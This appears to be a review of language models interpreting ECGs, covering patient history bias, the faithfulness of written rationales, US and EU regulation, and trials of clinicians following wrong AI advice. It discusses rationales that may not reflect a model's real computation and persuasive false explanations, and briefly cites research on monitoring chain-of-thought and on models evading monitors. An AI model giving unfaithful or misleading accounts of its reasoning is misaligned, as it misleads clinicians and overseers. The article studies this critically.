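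Li and colleagues' case study shows that a model may make little use of a patient's details. After the model reported signs of two heart attacks and ischaemia, a user who described herself as a 69-year-old grandmother asked it for suggestions. It recommended a balanced diet, exercise, sleep, regular check-ups and following doctors' advice. These suggestions would suit almost anyone and took no account of the findings the model had just reported, though Li and colleagues present the conversation as evidence that users can add information such as age and medical history.

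### Comparing an ECG with an earlier one

Some of ECG-QA's comparison questions are about two ECGs from the same patient, for example which abnormalities are new. *HeartcareGPT* (2025) adapts these questions for its own benchmark and keeps them separate from comparisons between different patients.

Li and colleagues tested their model on questions comparing two recordings by putting both in the same prompt, labelled first and second. It answered 78.9% of the yes-or-no questions about the same patient correctly, and 61.9% after the tracings were randomly swapped, so it was using the tracings to some extent. On open questions it scored only 15.2%, while MedViLL, the best of the older systems in the comparison, scored 22.0%.

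An answer had to match the reference exactly, so a model that named two of three new abnormalities got no credit. Even so, the open questions are closer to clinical work, where nobody tells the doctor which change to look for.

Rescaling the signals may also hide some changes. Li and colleagues rescaled every lead of every recording to run between its own lowest and highest values. A doctor checking for a thickening ventricle needs to see whether the waves have grown taller, but if the tallest wave in V5 doubled from 1.5 to 3 mV between two ECGs, it would reach the top of the scale in both.

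Another approach is to turn the earlier ECGs into text. *ECG-Expert-QA* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) contains 47,211 question-and-answer pairs built from real records and generated cases. One example summarises eight ECGs of one patient over 28 months. The first suggested atrial flutter, a fast rhythm of the atria, and later ones showed first-degree AV block and a prolonged QT interval. A model can answer questions about this summary without comparing any tracings, so a good score would mainly show that it can follow a written history.

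The reference answers don't always use the history well either, although Wang and colleagues describe their question-and-answer pairs as validated by experts. For this patient, whose last ECG showed a slow heart rate and AV block, the answer on treatment recommends beta-blockers or calcium channel blockers, but beta-blockers and some calcium channel blockers slow the heart further. The answer also suggests amiodarone or sotalol, which both lengthen the QT interval. A doctor might have reasons to use these drugs with close monitoring, but a model trained on this answer would learn to overlook two warnings in the record.

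### History helps and misleads doctors too

Doctors also read ECGs differently when they know the history. Cruz, Edwards and colleagues (2012), in *The effect of clinical history on accuracy of electrocardiograph interpretation among doctors*, gave 132 doctors in Sydney emergency departments 30 ECGs, three for each of ten diagnoses. In each set of three, one came with a history suggesting the right diagnosis, one with a history suggesting a wrong one, and one with no history.

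A helpful history raised the doctors' scores by 42% compared with no history, and a misleading one lowered them by 34%. For the senior doctors, that means reading about 8.9 out of ten ECGs correctly with a helpful history, 6.3 with none and 4.1 with a misleading one. Junior doctors scored lower throughout, but the effect was proportionally similar. The researchers wrote the histories to point clearly one way or the other, so everyday notes would probably have a weaker effect.

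Other experiments found smaller benefits. Hatala, Norman and Brooks (1999), in *Impact of a clinical scenario on accuracy of electrocardiogram interpretation*, tested 30 medical students, 15 residents and 15 cardiologists on ten ECGs. A correct history improved accuracy by 4% to 12%. A misleading history reduced it by 19% for students and 25% for residents but only 5% for cardiologists, which suggests that expertise partly protects doctors from being misled. Cruz and colleagues did not find this effect, possibly because most of their senior doctors were still in specialist training.

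The benefit also depends on the type of abnormality. In *Clinically contextualised ECG interpretation*, a short case description raised the scores of senior students and residents by only three percentage points on abnormal rhythms, and junior students gained nothing. All three groups improved on abnormal wave shapes. This makes sense because the timing of the beats usually identifies a rhythm, while the same ST elevation can have several causes.

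Hatala and colleagues also found that readers given a misleading history reported different findings from the same tracing, so the history affected what they saw as well as what they concluded. Combining those findings with the history counts the history twice, which is an error under Bayes' rule. A list of findings that a doctor or a model writes after reading the history is therefore weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it looks.

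Language models may be at least as easy to mislead. In Afolabi and colleagues' test, wrong hints usually swayed the general-purpose models, although the questions involved no ECGs and the hints were blunter than a misleading history. Researchers could use Cruz and colleagues' design to test language models on ECGs. They would give a model each ECG with a helpful history, with a misleading history and with no history, then check whether its stated findings changed along with its diagnosis.

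Cruz and colleagues discuss a simple precaution for doctors, which is to read the ECG first without the history and then with it. They also suggest seeking more information when the two conflict, but note that there is little evidence for preferring one precaution over another. The first precaution is easy to apply to a model. A clinician could ask it to record the rate, intervals and ST segments before it sees the history, so that any later change to them would be visible.

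## Why is visible reasoning said to matter in medical AI?

Supporters argue that written rationales help doctors catch errors, judge how far to trust an answer, and give reasons for a diagnosis. Critics reply that doctors need proof of accuracy more than an explanation that may be false. Regulators have adopted parts of both views. Current US guidance on decision-support software does not require ECG software to explain each diagnosis, and neither do the parts of the EU's AI Act that already apply to such software.

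### A window into the model's reasoning

*OpenTSLM* extends the claim to ECGs, concluding from the cardiologists' ratings that its model offers clinicians and researchers "a transparent window into the model's reasoning". It argues that because trust is important in medicine, this transparency shows the value of applying language models to medical signals. It also suggests that the written interface is perhaps the greatest advantage of such models.

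The ratings don't support that conclusion. The cardiologists judged the quality of the rationales, and a rationale can be rated highly without showing how the model reached its answer. The developers did not test whether the rationales showed this.

"Trust" is also ambiguous. It can mean that clinicians rely on the model more, or that they have good reason to. A persuasive but false rationale could increase their reliance without giving them any better reason for it.

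A visible rationale could be useful even if it reveals nothing about the model's inner workings, because it can give the clinician something to compare with the tracing. For example, a clinician can check a reported PR interval of 240 ms against the tracing, but a classifier that reports only "first-degree AV block, 87%" provides no measurement to check.

### What each argument assumes

The arguments for visible reasoning depend on different properties of the rationale. Some require that it describe the tracing accurately, others that it reflect how the model reached its answer, and others only that a clinician can check it.

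| Argument | Premise | What the rationale has to be |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | The clinician can compare the stated evidence with the tracing | Checkable |
| Catching errors | Faults in the rationale are more common when the answer is wrong | Checkable, with faults that track wrong answers |
| Calibrated trust | An answer with better evidence is more likely to be right | True |
| Calibrated trust | The model will reason the same way about the next patient | Faithful |
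| Responsibility | The doctor can defend the diagnosis with the stated reasons | True and checkable |
| Responsibility | The patient can learn what the model's answer depended on | Faithful |

Visible reasoning is said to help clinicians catch a model's errors. For example, if a model diagnoses first-degree AV block and cites a PR interval of 240 ms, a clinician who measures 160 ms can reject the diagnosis. The false statement exposes the error, so rationales can help even when some are false, as long as their faults appear mainly when the answer is wrong.

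A hypothetical model is wrong on 20 of 100 ECGs. If clinicians find faults in the rationales for 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, they will question 12 wrong answers and 8 right ones, so 60% of the answers they question will be wrong. If they find faults in 60% of the rationales for wrong and right answers alike, they will question 12 wrong answers and 48 right ones. Only 20% of those will be wrong, the same as if they had picked answers at random.

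The second situation may better describe current models. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, most rationales contained a finding that the check did not confirm, and the accuracy of the findings was only weakly related to the accuracy of the answers.

A rationale saves work only if checking it takes less effort than reading the ECG from scratch. Checking the stated findings also can't reveal omissions, so a clinician who confirms them all may still miss a long QT interval that the model never mentioned.

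A rationale is supposed to help clinicians decide how much to trust a model's reading of a particular ECG. An accuracy figure shows how often the model is right on average, but not which ECGs it got wrong. A clear, measured finding in the rationale deserves more trust than a vague description of a noisy tracing. This helps only if the rationale shows when the evidence is weak. GPT-4o had to write OpenTSLM's training rationales without expressing doubt, so OpenTSLM had little chance to learn to express it.

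A calibrated probability can help clinicians decide how much to trust a diagnosis, even without an explanation. About 90% of the diagnoses to which a calibrated model gives a 90% probability are right, so clinicians can rely on those more than on diagnoses given 60%. But a probability doesn't show the reasons for a diagnosis, so clinicians can't weigh those reasons against information the model lacks, such as the fact that an electrode was misplaced.

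Doctors also carry their trust in a model from one patient to the next. A doctor who has seen a model justify AV block by the PR interval on twenty ECGs will expect it to measure the interval on the next one. If the model has instead been copying the diagnosis printed by the ECG machine, it may fail on a page without one. Even if all twenty rationales were true, the doctor could not have foreseen this from them unless they were also faithful, meaning that they showed how the model reached its answer.

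The doctor who signs a report is responsible for it and needs a medical reason for the diagnosis beyond the software's output. If the doctor confirms that the PR interval is 240 ms, that measurement justifies the diagnosis however the model arrived at it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew a similar distinction between how someone comes to an idea and what justifies it. The rationale in a signed report therefore has to be true, but it doesn't have to show how the model reached its answer.

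A patient may want to know whether the model's answer depended on, for example, their age, their sex or a doctor's earlier note. A rationale could be medically correct and still leave this out. A hospital investigating why its software missed a heart attack also needs a faithful account of what the answer depended on.

Sometimes a doctor can't check a model's reasons at all. When a model detects a narrowed heart valve from an ECG, for example, the doctor usually can't confirm the diagnosis by looking at the tracing and has to rely on the model's past accuracy or order a scan. The argument for accepting an accurate model without an explanation is strongest in such cases.

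### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. Plausible theories, by contrast, have often led doctors to adopt useless or harmful treatments. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation, but the accuracy has to be shown for the specific task the system will perform.

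On this view, a hospital should choose a well-tested classifier that produces no explanations over a less accurate language model that produces fluent ones. But the argument does not justify using the language models tested so far, because their accuracy on unselected ward ECGs was too poor to meet London's condition.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug stays the same after its trial, while a company can change the model behind a chatbot without telling its users. A model can also be accurate on past records for a reason that would make it dangerous in use.

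*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, and one learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because the hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. A model that used this pattern would score well on the hospitals' records. But because the researchers could read the rule, they noticed that doctors who used the model to decide who could safely go home could send home the patients who most needed care.

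Old records are the wrong test, as a defender of London's position could point out, and a trial of the model in actual use would have revealed the danger. But that trial would have put patients at risk to find an error that someone could have found by inspecting the model. The example supports inspecting a model before anyone uses it more than it supports showing doctors a rationale for every patient.

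Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a different objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods can't justify decisions about individual patients, though they don't deny that a good explanation would be valuable. They mainly criticise methods applied to a model after it has been trained, such as heat maps that colour the parts of an image that most affected the model's output.

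A heat map shows which part of the ECG the model responded to, but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights the ST segment, the model may have used its height, its shape or some electrical noise. Clinicians tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used. Such explanation methods are also only approximations, and nobody can guarantee that an explanation is right for a particular patient. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend thorough testing, including on data from other hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations before a model can be used clinically. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model across many cases.

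Unlike a heat map, a written rationale can state the feature as well as its location, as in "ST elevation of 0.3 mV in V2 and V3", so a clinician can check it. But it may be a worse approximation of how the model reached its answer. Software calculates a heat map from the model itself, whereas a language model can produce a plausible sentence about the ST segment from what it has learned about medical writing.

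### Models that are readable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable. But in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues that developers should respond by building models whose actual calculations people can follow.

If a simple model used to explain a complex one always agreed with it, the simple model could replace it. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, and the doctor doesn't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. With well-chosen data, the difference is often small or absent, and being able to see mistakes can help developers improve the model.

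The old rule-based ECG programs come close to what Rudin wants. The rule such a program cites is the one that produced its answer, so the explanation is faithful, although it may be false if the program mismeasured the tracing. Readable design therefore helps patients and investigators see what an answer depended on, but the clinician still has to check the measurement.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for data that already come as meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure. An ECG starts as thousands of voltages, and the most accurate programs for interpreting ECGs are mostly neural networks. Developers can compromise by using a neural network to find the waves and explicit rules to reach the diagnosis, as Oh and colleagues did for their answer key. Users can then inspect every step from the measurements to the diagnosis.

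A large language model's internal workings are very hard to interpret, but its written reasoning looks like the explanation Rudin asks for. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn against mistaking this text for a true account of how the model works. They argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding how a model reached its answer, because the text can differ from the internal computation. In high-stakes fields such as medicine, they want developers to test whether the stated steps affect the answer.

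Others think written reasoning can be useful without being a full explanation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that models cannot complete some hard tasks without writing out intermediate steps. Those steps are then part of the calculation, and a reader can learn something from them. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of reasoning from text that merely justifies an answer.

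This defence seems weak for much of ECG reading. Recognising atrial fibrillation doesn't require many written steps. CardioThink was almost as accurate when trained to answer directly as when trained to write its reasoning first, so a model could give a diagnosis without depending on its rationale. The defence may be stronger for harder cases, where a model must combine several measurements with a patient's drugs, symptoms and earlier ECGs.

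### What the US guidance asks for

US law gives software makers a reason to show the basis of a recommendation, because doing so can help to exempt their products from medical device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an ECG machine.
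2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The guidance is not binding, although the criteria are law.

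Software that reads ECGs fails the first criterion. The FDA treats an ECG waveform as a pattern, and software that measures it or detects an abnormal rhythm as a device. A clear rationale doesn't exempt a model from device regulation, because failing one criterion is enough. Giving the model a picture of the ECG is unlikely to change this, since analysing a medical image fails the same criterion. Even software that examines five successive intervals between heartbeats from a portable monitor, and only recommends further tests, is a device.

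The FDA treats written reports differently. If a health professional notes signs of atrial fibrillation on an ECG report, that note counts as medical information, and software that uses it to list treatment options could qualify for the exemption. But software that combines reported ST changes with blood tests to identify possible heart attacks is a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision.

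Much of what the FDA recommends under the fourth criterion concerns accuracy. The FDA says makers should state who the software is for, what information it uses, how they developed it, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also give the professional relevant details about the patient and point out missing or corrupted data. Both London and Ghassemi and colleagues could support most of these recommendations.

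The FDA also wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because it doesn't show the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A rationale that named plausible variables but not the ones that affected the output would not provide this information. The example therefore implies a need for faithfulness, although the FDA does not use that term or describe a test for it.

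Showing the basis for a recommendation is not enough if the professional has no time to examine it. The FDA notes that automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem the software did not flag, and that urgency makes this bias worse. Software for urgent decisions therefore can't meet the fourth criterion, no matter how well its reasoning is explained. This would include software that interprets ECGs for a suspected heart attack, one of the most common reasons for an urgent ECG.

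Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements on some other software merely because it gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate. The change doesn't help ECG-reading software, because it applies only to software that meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes earlier criticism that the 2022 version imposed conditions with arguably no basis in law. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment.

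All of these criteria depend on what the software is intended to do, so it is less clear how they apply when doctors upload ECGs to a general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not offer for diagnosis.

### What the EU AI Act asks for, and when

The EU's AI Act has more direct rules on transparency and human oversight, but most of those relevant to ECG software do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on whether a system is covered by Annex I, which lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, or Annex III, which lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring.

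| Provision | What it asks for | Date for ECG software that counts as a high-risk medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4, AI literacy | Makers and users take steps to help their staff understand AI | Already applies |
| Article 13, transparency | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy and limitations | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14, human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output and override it | 2 August 2028 |
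| Article 26, duties of users such as hospitals | They follow the instructions and give oversight to people with suitable training and authority | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | An affected person can ask how AI contributed to a decision | Covers only Annex III uses |

Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, but the instructions it requires have to cover the system's ability to explain that output only "where applicable". A probability with good instructions might therefore be enough. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a written rationale with every answer, or explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful. Article 14 is closer to the error-catching argument, because under it a person should be able to recognise when to disregard the system.

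Article 86 of the AI Act gives a stronger right to fewer people. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A hospital could probably meet this duty by explaining what the software flagged and why the doctor agreed, without a faithful account of the model's calculation.

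Ordinary ECG interpretation is not an Annex III use, but the triage of emergency patients is, so the Article 86 right to an explanation might cover an ECG tool that helps decide who receives care first. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027, so patients may not be able to use the right before then. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, identifies the main existing right as the one in EU data protection law on automated decisions. That right generally covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it would not usually apply when a doctor has properly reviewed the ECG.

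An ECG system lawfully put on the EU market before 2 August 2028 will have to meet the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The rules for medical devices could also change before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection. It can then limit the matching duties in the AI Act, including those on transparency and human oversight.

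In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law that goes further. An extract in CPME (2026), a set of amendments proposed by an association of European doctors, shows that the reform would move medical devices from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. In July 2026 the EU moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

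The wider device reform is still going through the European Parliament. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. If the final law includes the move to Section B, any transparency and human oversight duties for ECG software would have to come through device law instead of directly from Articles 13 and 14.

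## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong reading?

No published trial appears to have tested whether a language model's rationale helps clinicians catch a wrong ECG reading. Experiments with other explanations and other medical images give only weak grounds for expecting it to, because clinicians often followed wrong advice and explanations did little to prevent this. In the most relevant trial, radiologists diagnosed more accurately when they could read a language model's reasoning, but they followed its wrong answers about as often as radiologists who saw little or no reasoning.

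### Wrong computer readings on ECGs

ECG machines printed diagnoses long before language models existed, so researchers have had time to study how doctors respond to wrong ones. These experiments provide evidence about doctors' behavior but little about the accuracy of today's software, because the researchers usually decided how many of the readings would be wrong.

*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, by Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), reports one of the early experiments. Thirty residents read 23 ECGs with or without the computer's diagnosis, and its wrong diagnoses significantly influenced them, according to *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, by Novotny, Bond and colleagues.

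Novotny and colleagues ran a larger experiment at a hospital in Brno. Thirty junior doctors, half of them training in cardiology, read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. In one round they had no suggestion. In another they had a single suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for half of the ECGs. In the last they chose among four suggestions, which always included the right diagnosis.

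The cardiology trainees agreed with 89.6% of the correct single suggestions and 30.7% of the wrong ones. The other trainees agreed with 87.5% and 42.3%. Bond and colleagues (2018) analysed the same 9,000 readings in *Automation bias in medicine*, so their results are not independent evidence. They report that a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others.

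Both groups did better with four suggestions than with none, and Novotny and colleagues recommend that ECG machines offer several. But the list always included the right answer, which no real program can guarantee, and the doctors had already read each ECG twice.

A wrong reading can also change the treatment without changing the diagnosis. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, gave more than 100 residents the same ECG, with or without an erroneous computer interpretation. The error did not affect how the residents read the tracing, but 30% of those shown the error recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. The study used only one ECG, but it suggests that scoring only the diagnosis can miss some of the harm.

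*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of Swedish primary care, found that ECG software wrongly diagnosed one of these rhythms in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors failed to correct 36 of the errors, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need.

### Written explanations for ECG diagnoses

The experiment closest to the missing trial also predates today's language models. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena to read 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The system's diagnoses were right for 70% of the ECGs. A cardiologist wrote its explanations and made 8 of the 20 wrong or partly irrelevant.

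About half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, while the others saw the system's diagnosis from the start. Everyone then read the explanation, had the chance to change their answer, and rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful the explanation was.

The participants rated correct explanations only slightly higher than wrong ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Twenty explanations may be too few to detect a moderate difference. But if cardiologists could easily tell when an explanation was wrong, the difference should have been large, especially since one thing they rated was whether the explanation was plausible and correct.

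Participants who rated the explanations more highly tended to correct more of their wrong diagnoses (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation with changing right diagnoses to wrong ones was weaker, at 0.39, and not significant. This is mildly encouraging, but every participant saw the explanations, so there was no comparison group to show how many diagnoses participants would have changed after a second look alone.

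### Heat maps over biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomised 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see an AI model's predictions with or without explanations in the form of heat maps. The participants used each patient's history, test results and chest X-ray to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing failure. For some patients, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

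| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The biased model lowered it by eleven points, and explanations recovered only about two of them. The 95% confidence interval for that benefit runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial rules out a full recovery but not a modest one.

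The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These could have alerted clinicians to a flaw in the model, but the clinicians' accuracy did not recover. A written rationale might make such a flaw easier to recognise, but only if it stated what had really produced the answer.

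### Doctors using language models that are sometimes wrong

Training doctors in the weaknesses of language models does not prevent them from following the models' errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

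Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice containing planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial did not vary whether physicians saw any reasoning and had no group without AI, so it only compares the effects of flawed and error-free advice.

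Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved physicians' performance in two later randomised trials, but in neither did physicians using AI clearly outperform the AI alone.

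### When radiologists could read the reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 US radiologists to four groups to compare different forms of explanation. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

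The radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only the diagnosis, although the confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference is wide (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

Their data on wrong answers do not support that explanation. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. For those who saw the diagnosis with only a brief text, the rate was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the text was correct. Faulty reasoning also did not make radiologists less likely to accept a correct diagnosis. They agreed with GPT-4's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when its explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right.

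Part of the benefit probably came from GPT-4 giving better answers. It was right on 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not, which alone could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five points. When the researchers kept only cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant effect. Radiologists shown the reasoning scored 94.0% on these cases, and those shown only the diagnosis scored 89.6%. This comparison leaves out the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answers. A separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the answers and explanations still favoured the reasoning.

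The list of five diagnoses was the worst format for catching errors. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The benefit of several suggestions in Brno may therefore not carry over to a list that a model has ranked by likelihood.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

Developers can also give clinicians published evidence to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and shows the guideline and textbook passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

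The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no passage supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and they do not prove that the passages misled anyone. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have already found it convincing and read the passages generously. The study also had no group that saw the answers without passages. But the physicians had to judge every passage before giving a final answer, which is more checking than a busy doctor is likely to do. They still abandoned 15 right answers for wrong ones that seemed to have support.

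### Something to check and something to believe

A rationale gives clinicians something to check, but it also gives them a reason to agree with the reading, even if they don't check it. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

Persuasion alone can raise average accuracy when the model is more accurate than its users. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physician was wrong and CORA right in 171 decisions, while the physician was right and CORA wrong in 48. Suppose an explanation made physicians 10 percentage points more likely to switch to CORA's answer, whether or not it was right. It would correct about 17 decisions and make about 5 correct ones wrong, so overall accuracy would rise by 1.7 points even though physicians were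 no better at spotting errors.

If a model is less accurate than its users, the same explanation would lower their accuracy. This is more likely with the general-purpose models tested on ward ECGs, which missed most abnormalities. Explanations could therefore help clinicians in a radiology or dermatology trial with a strong model but lower their accuracy in ECG reading.

Checking an explanation also takes time. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the step-by-step reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare output. At 240 words a minute, a radiologist would need about 47 seconds to read the reasoning and 16 to read the bare output, before comparing either with the scan. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), researchers withheld the model's reasoning from primary care doctors largely because it was too long to review before seeing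 each patient. They also doubt that showing it would have improved the doctors' diagnoses, but they did not test this.

People are more likely to defer to an answer that is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. An ECG rationale is relatively easy to check because the evidence is on the same page and a clinician can measure one interval in seconds. Checking becomes harder when the rationale describes six intervals and the shape of the waves in twelve leads.

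### Confidence, time and trust

Advice can change how sure doctors feel without making them more accurate. In Brno, the cardiology trainees' average confidence in their correct readings rose from 7.95 out of 10 without a suggestion to 8.17 with one, and the other trainees' from 6.96 to 7.36. Bond and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion also made doctors' confidence a less reliable sign of their accuracy. Explanations may add to misplaced confidence. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to be more confident in a model's wrong predictions when it gave more explanation.

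The evidence on whether GPT-4 and similar models save physicians time is mixed. In the 2024 trial, physicians with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds on each case and those without it spent 565, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. General cardiologists in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reported that a language model saved them time in 50.5% of cases and increased their confidence in 52.3%. In 6.5% of cases, they also noticed a false statement likely to matter clinically. These figures are based on the cardiologists' own impressions and exclude any errors they missed.

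Clinicians' opinions of a tool are a poor guide to its effect. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study found all three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed between formats. In Siena, participants who rated the explanations highly ended with much more trust in AI (a correlation of 0.71), yet ratings were almost the same for right and wrong explanations. Distrust may not protect doctors from wrong readings either. Most clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* said they did not trust computer readings of ECGs, and one called them "wildly inaccurate", but the interviews did not test whether they would reject a particular wrong reading.

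### Does expertise protect doctors?

Expertise helps, but even very experienced doctors follow wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
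|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The ECG studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In Brno, the cardiology trainees accepted fewer wrong suggestions than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Siena, the less experienced readers' trust in AI rose significantly during the experiment, while the experts' did not.

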